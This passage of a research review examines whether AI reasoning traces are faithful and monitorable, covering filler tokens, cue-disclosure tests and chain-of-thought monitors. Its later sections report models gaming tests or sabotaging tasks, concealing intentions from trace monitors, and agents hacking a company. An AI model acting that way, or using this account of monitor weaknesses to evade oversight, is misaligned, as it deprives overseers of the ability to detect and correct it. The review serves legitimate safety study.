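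Removing information from the hidden states is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, on one logic task, removing the direction linked to the answer token changed whether a 32-billion-parameter model's answer was right in up to 55% of cases. The effect was largest in the late layers, where the direction may only help the model write the answer token, so removing it could disrupt the output without affecting an earlier decision.

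The reasoning itself can also supply what a direct answer lacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copies hidden states from written reasoning into a run in which the model answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Those states must have contained something the direct run had failed to compute or use.

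### Which sentences change the answer

A false sentence may do no harm because the answer never depended on it. Scalena and colleagues restored the trace sentence by sentence and measured how the model's confidence in its answer changed. They call the sentence that raised confidence the most the *commitment boundary*. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in traces by gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% in traces by gpt-oss-20b. Although they had excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, the traces often continued well past the point where the answer had settled.

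They then changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the AIME 2025 problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary. An error that comes after the answer has formed is therefore much less likely to change it.

But the comparison exaggerates the difference. When testing errors before the boundary, Scalena and colleagues deleted the rest of the trace, which left the model no room to recover, whereas they left the correct working in place when testing errors after it. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the later steps have little to no influence.

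Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored individual steps. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how far the probability of its original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

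½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a recent open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these low-scoring steps checked earlier work. In one example, the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers before it.

A step with a low score may still be useful, because the model has to answer straight after the step and the score misses any effect that comes through later steps. In the pencil problem, 3 × 12 = 36 might barely change an immediate answer yet determine what the model writes next. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores later in the trace, a result that at first seems to conflict with the early commitment boundaries.

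Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided the problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different sentence. They then compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after a replacement that differed in meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the answers most, and calculations changed them less. When the researchers forced an immediate answer instead, calculations had the largest effect.

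A trace with a sound plan and a wrong calculation may therefore keep the part that most influences the answer. But Bogdan and colleagues replaced calculations with other sentences the model might have written, not with deliberate errors, so a false calculation could still lead to a wrong answer. Their main results also come from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten problems, which they chose because the model solved them between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

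### More computation from more tokens

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so an immediate answer gets a limited amount of computation. Every extra token adds computation that the answer can draw on, whatever its content. If wrong reasoning helps only by adding computation, the same number of dot tokens should help as much. If written steps helped much more than dots, that would be evidence against this explanation.

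Dots can't replace every kind of working. A written 36 returns to the model as input, so the next calculation can start from it, but a dot carries no result to build on. Dots therefore suit problems whose parts a model can solve in parallel, not long sequences in which each step needs the previous result.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that a commercial model did not benefit from such filler tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that a model can learn to use them. They trained a model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum:

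xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because the sums 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in zero. Each dot can handle one pair of strings, and the next layer can check for a third string that completes it.

With 12 strings, the model was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without, which is near chance. But this success depended on the training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained sums of all the pairs, written so that the model could compute them in parallel. On a slightly longer version of the task, training on dots alone gave about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Training on reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results also failed in eight of nine runs. The small maze models that succeeded with swapped traces may have similarly benefited from extra tokens.

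Some large models now use filler without special training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model answered without written reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models on tasks with clear intermediate values, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Their prompts included five worked examples that also contained filler.

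| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler might help merely as a cue that the question is harder or needs a more careful answer. To check what the dots contribute, Brauer and colleagues took the internal values that DeepSeek V3 stored for the dots after one question and inserted them into its run on another. On the task with one recalled number, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model produced that answer in 13% of cases, so the stored values evidently held information about the particular question.

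In other tests, filler made little difference or reduced accuracy. *Think Fast* (2026) finds practically no effect when it pools results across many benchmarks, although repeating the question helped some models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time in one set-up. Adding a run of Fibonacci numbers improved this slightly, but adding lists of animals or fruits reduced it almost to zero.

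Even where filler helps, models probably don't treat written reasoning as filler. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots instead of written steps, the intermediate values were spread across the dots. When it wrote out its steps, they found that each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. Unlike dots, wrong reasoning also contains false numbers that the model may copy.

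### Memorised answers and scores that reward length

The last explanation is that the result is partly an artefact of the test, because the model may have memorised the answers. A model that relies on memory should fail much more often on new questions of the same form. Phan and colleagues found recoveries on new problems, which is evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Probes do little to distinguish recalled answers from ones the model has worked out, because both would be equally detectable before the reasoning.

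An answer in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that models' performance depended much more on whether the prompt showed the final answer than on the wording of the reasoning. Its tests used mainly one text dataset, but the finding is a reason to check that supposedly wrong feedback doesn't contain the right answer.

Length matters when the score depends on coverage or a judge's preference. A longer revision can include more of the required words or points even if it ignores the feedback, as in the replication of Self-Refine. If length explains the gain, irrelevant padding or simple expansion should also raise the score, and the gain should shrink when the drafts and revisions are equally long. Length can't explain why a numerical answer changes from wrong to right.

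### Telling the explanations apart

In the original pencil example, the feedback blames the subtraction, although the multiplication is wrong. The model therefore can't have reached 27 because the feedback identified the faulty step. A score that rewards length can't explain the answer either. The model may still have been lucky on its second attempt, avoided 29 because the feedback rejected it, solved the problem afresh, benefited from the extra tokens, or remembered the answer.

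One experiment could separate them. It would use new problems of the same form with larger numbers, hard enough for the model to fail sometimes. Each run would show the model a wrong draft with an error in the multiplication, followed by one of these:

- nothing
- dots, as many as there are tokens in the longest comment
- the statement that the draft is wrong
- that statement, with the blame on the subtraction
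- that statement, with the blame on the multiplication and a false product

The experimenter would score a single revision and repeat each run many times. Because a failed draft can itself do harm, the experimenter would also test the model with only the question, once with room to work through it and once with an instruction to answer immediately. Pairing the same comments with correct drafts would measure how much a false verdict harms the answer.

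| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Extra attempts and a reliable check | No comment makes one revision better than one fresh answer. The score rises only when a check can choose among several attempts |
| The verdict alone | All three comments with the verdict do equally well, and better than dots or nothing. They also spoil right drafts |
| The right place and the wrong fix | Blaming the multiplication works better than blaming the subtraction, despite the false product |
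| Solving afresh | The model does about as well when it answers immediately, and the false product does not carry through to its answer |
| Extra computation | Dots work as well as the comments |
| A memorised answer | The model does much better on published problems than on new ones of equal difficulty |

More than one of these explanations is likely to hold. For example, a loop's score could rise because the model gets extra attempts, and the model could get one of those attempts right by solving the problem afresh.

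### Which explanation fits which task

The match below is tentative, because most of the studies tested only one or two of the explanations.

| Kind of task | Most plausible explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a program that checks the answer, such as graph colouring | Extra attempts and a reliable check | Detailed feedback helped greatly in Blocksworld |
| Multiple-choice questions with a reliable verdict | The verdict alone, since it removes one of a few options | Models often return to rejected options |
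| Programs, plans and other work with local errors | The right place and the wrong fix | No experiment has varied the place and the fix separately |
| Recall and short arithmetic | Solving afresh, or memory if the questions are public | Wrong reasoning can override an answer the model could give directly |
| Hard mathematics and science | Errors in discarded attempts, or after the answer has settled | Errors before that point often change the answer |
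| Recalling and combining a few facts without written steps | Extra computation | Filler has no overall effect across many benchmarks |
| Writing judged on coverage or preference | Scores that reward length | Feedback meant for the particular draft helped more than generic advice |

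## What a reasoning trace can and cannot be trusted for

People read reasoning traces to check whether an answer is right, to learn how the model reached it, or to look for signs that the model intends something its users wouldn't want. To check an answer, readers only need the steps to be true of the problem, even if the model reached the answer another way. To learn how the model reached it, they need a faithful trace. A trace that isn't fully faithful can still reveal unwanted intentions, since one sentence may be enough, but the model has to write that sentence in words the reader can understand.

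### Checking whether an answer is right

A right answer doesn't certify the reasoning before it. Arcuschin and colleagues give a clear example from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The problem asks for every positive whole number n that allows positive whole numbers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. A short proof exists. For n = 2, all three numbers must be divisible by 3, and for larger n they must all be even. Dividing them by 3 or 2 gives a smaller solution with the same property, and whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever. The trace contains none of this argument, so it gives the correct value of n without a proof.

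Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such leaps in correct answers to 215 Putnam problems, after excluding problems with easily guessed answers. A judge model examined the important steps, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. In the three pairs of models they compared, those trained to produce long reasoning made leaps less often, by about 17 percentage points. When DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged steps from their own traces, they classified the same leaps as clearly illogical. A separate check can therefore find flaws that the trace doesn't mention, though this doesn't prove that the models had detected them while writing.

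A flawed step, for its part, doesn't condemn the answer. How far it should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often flawed steps come before right and wrong answers on that kind of task. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a flawed step appears in 20% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. All these numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
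|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed step | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| No flawed step | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Finding a flawed step lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of a right answer after finding a flaw = odds before × P(flaw | right) / P(flaw | wrong)

Here the odds before are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. That is close to the 49.5% in GRACE only by coincidence.

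If flawed steps appeared in 40% of right cases and 50% of wrong ones, finding one would lower the chance only to 76%. If they appeared in 2% of right cases and all of the wrong ones, roughly as in the early audit of LaMDA, it would fall to 7%. The starting accuracy matters just as much. With the original 20% and 80%:

| Share of answers that are right | After a flawed step | After no flawed step |
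|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% |

A reader who applies a model's average accuracy to an unusually hard question will trust the answer too much, whether or not the trace contains a flaw. Finding several flaws in one trace doesn't justify multiplying by the ratio once for each flaw, because mistakes tend to occur together, for instance when a later step copies an earlier error.

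These figures assume a reader who never misjudges a step. If the reader instead spots 70% of flawed traces and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, the chance that the answer is right is 60% when the reader objects and 88% when they don't. Careless checking therefore makes both an objection and the lack of one weaker evidence about the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. This isn't true of every task. In the invented example, a flaw divides the odds that the answer is right by four and a clean trace multiplies them by four, so the two are equally informative. The asymmetry appears when many wrong answers come with clean-looking traces. If flaws were visible in 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a flaw would divide the odds by eight, while a clean trace would multiply them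 by only about 1.6.

Choosing between answers by how convincing their traces look could favor polished but incorrect reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that such reasoning can dominate the pool when a system generates thousands of candidate solutions and picks the "best" one.

### Learning how the model reached its answer

Even a trace that passes every check may have had no part in producing the answer, for example if the model remembered it. Sometimes the problem shows only when someone compares two traces. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the things compared, and had 15 models answer each question ten times. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and then the reverse. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes". Asked each question 200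 times in a larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash said "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. It gave a different argument for each question, and either might pass a check on its own. It correctly compared the hemispheres for the first, but for the second it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

The researchers flagged a pair if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These models are no longer current. The rates also don't estimate how many traces are unfaithful, because a model with a weaker lean, or a lean towards the right answer, would not be flagged.

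The models also may not have settled on an answer and then justified it. Rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which then lead to a different answer. In the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, only the facts changed in about half of the pairs, such as two release dates for one film. Different recall could explain many of these, but it can't explain the about 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

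Another way to find what a trace leaves out is to plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint that a particular option is right. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention it. The disclosure rate is

number of traces that mention the cue / number of traces in which the cue changed the answer

A low rate of mentioning the cue shows that traces omit an influence the experimenter knows was there, but not that everything else in them is false. A high rate applies only to the kinds of cue tested.

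*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent study of whether reasoning models' traces are faithful. Kambhampati and colleagues describe it as showing that answers are not always faithful to the traces that precede them, and say this surprised the field only because people had assumed the two were closely connected. Training may make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a later study by Turpin and colleagues in which training models to verbalise such influences cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

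In defense of traces, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the good objection in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that tests of faithfulness typically use simple question answering and don't separate what a model tends to write from what it needs to write. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about its traces on problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps. This defense is limited, because a model that needs to write out a calculation doesn't need to write down why it preferred one conclusion.

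No single test covers every way a trace can be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three failures to the tests that can reveal them. The last column adds a reason for caution about each.

| Failure | Test | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it | The test covers only the cues someone thought to plant |
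| The model needs the extra computation, but the text doesn't reflect it | Change or remove steps and see whether accuracy falls | A model that used the step may notice the change and repair it |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the trace and see whether accuracy falls | Rewording can also remove detail, or the doubts that prompt a model to check its work |

### Watching for unwanted intentions

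An automated monitor reads a model's trace, usually along with its actions, and flags anything suspicious for a person or another program to handle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well others can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Korbak and colleagues argue that traces might reveal intentions, partly because models often write their reasoning down even when they don't have to. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces. Developers usually reward the final answer rather than the trace, so training puts less pressure on the trace than on the answer to look innocent. This is only a tendency, though, and changes in training could remove it.

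The other reason is stronger, and it comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Within a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, and that a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence. Each stretch without writing covers at most 100 steps, so the model must write something and build on it at least nine times. With L layers and d steps, the minimum is

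d / L − 1

rounded up to a whole number. Filler dots don't avoid this limit. So if a harmful plan takes enough sequential reasoning, some of the information that the model uses must pass through the trace. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier work by Emmons and colleagues found that traces do become a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks, which makes the models easier to monitor.

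Korbak and colleagues acknowledge three limits to the argument. The words in a trace could mean something different to the model than to a reader. The trace could also contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. Finally, some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, and that this version tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek then used additional data and filtering to reduce the mixing in the version it released. Traces may therefore be readable partly because models are trained to make them so, and readable text need not mean what it appears to mean.

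Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words much as people do, because models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The maze experiments are weak evidence against this, since the models that succeeded with irrelevant traces had never learned a human language. Stronger evidence is that R1's predecessor mixed English and Chinese. Someone who reads both languages can still read the mixture, but it suggests that reinforcement learning for right answers doesn't preserve ordinary prose by itself. Korbak and colleagues also warn that more of this training could make traces harder to read.

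Models can also do more reasoning than before without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's measurements of this ability on mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. The limit on sequential steps still applies to any ordinary transformer, but fewer tasks now exceed it.

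### What an alarm or its absence means

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitoring a model's reasoning trace works better than monitoring only its actions, and that longer traces are typically more revealing. It describes leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it is a developer's judgement about something that didn't happen.

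An alarm is a reason to investigate further, and most alarms may be false if bad intentions are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 runs involve an unwanted plan, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real. Such a monitor can still be useful because having the model try again after an alarm may take few resources, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

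The ten missed runs are the harder problem. A clean trace lowers the chance of an unwanted plan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but only if the 90% detection rate from testing holds in real use. It may not hold for a model that is trying to avoid detection. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Korbak and colleagues likewise say that, for tasks that don't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety by itself.

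Training can also make traces better for one purpose and worse for another. Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding sound steps can improve the reasoning, which helps anyone checking an answer. But Korbak and colleagues warn that directly shaping a trace might make it a less faithful record of how the model makes decisions. Davies and Bearman see a particular danger in penalising traces for specific content, because the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions and keep the behaviour. It remains unclear how much a model can be trained in this way before its traces stop being useful for monitoring.

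### What developers now report

Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five things: outside access to raw traces and details of the model's design, a readability score, a set of faithfulness tests, the share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading traces improves the monitor. No company reported all five, though each appeared in at least one company's reports. The companies use different, mostly private tests, so their results are hard to compare.

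OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still considers Argon's traces legible and informative. In its own evaluations, however, Anthropic finds less unfaithful reasoning in more powerful models, though it still finds some.

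In the newest developer paper on the subject, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's methods of building and training models affect what a model can do without a trace and how well it can control what it writes in one. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), based on tests by AISI, a government institute, similarly reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than expected.

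### What a careful reader can do

Readers do best to check the answer before reading the trace, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. If a problem starts with three boxes of 12 pencils and 9 are sold, a reader can check the answer of 27 by adding back the 9 to get 36, the original number. A reader can also run a program on tests the model hasn't seen, or look up a historical claim. None of these checks depends on how the model reached its answer.

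If the reasoning matters in its own right, as it does in a proof or a lesson, each step needs a separate check. A person or another model can judge whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, without seeing the final answer. Hiding the answer keeps the checker from excusing a gap because the result is right. The checker should look for missing steps as well as false statements, since the Putnam trace cited an examination that it didn't contain. Automatic judges also need checking, since Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed only 14 of the 17 cases that their judge had flagged on problems from the 2024 Putnam.

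Readers should also check whether they have the actual trace or only a summary. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 hid its trace and sometimes offered a cleaned-up summary instead. A summary can help someone follow a solution, but it may leave out steps that the trace contains, and editing it can't test whether the model used its reasoning.

If the reader can edit the trace, they can test whether the answer depends on it by changing a number and letting the model continue, as in the experiments with inserted errors. Because answers vary by chance, the test requires several continuations from both the original and the edited trace. An unchanged answer may only mean that the model corrected the number.

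With a closed model, the reader can change the question instead. Asking whether X is bigger than Y, and then whether Y is bigger than X, can show that the model doesn't apply its argument consistently. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, since a model could get both right from memory and write a different justification each time.
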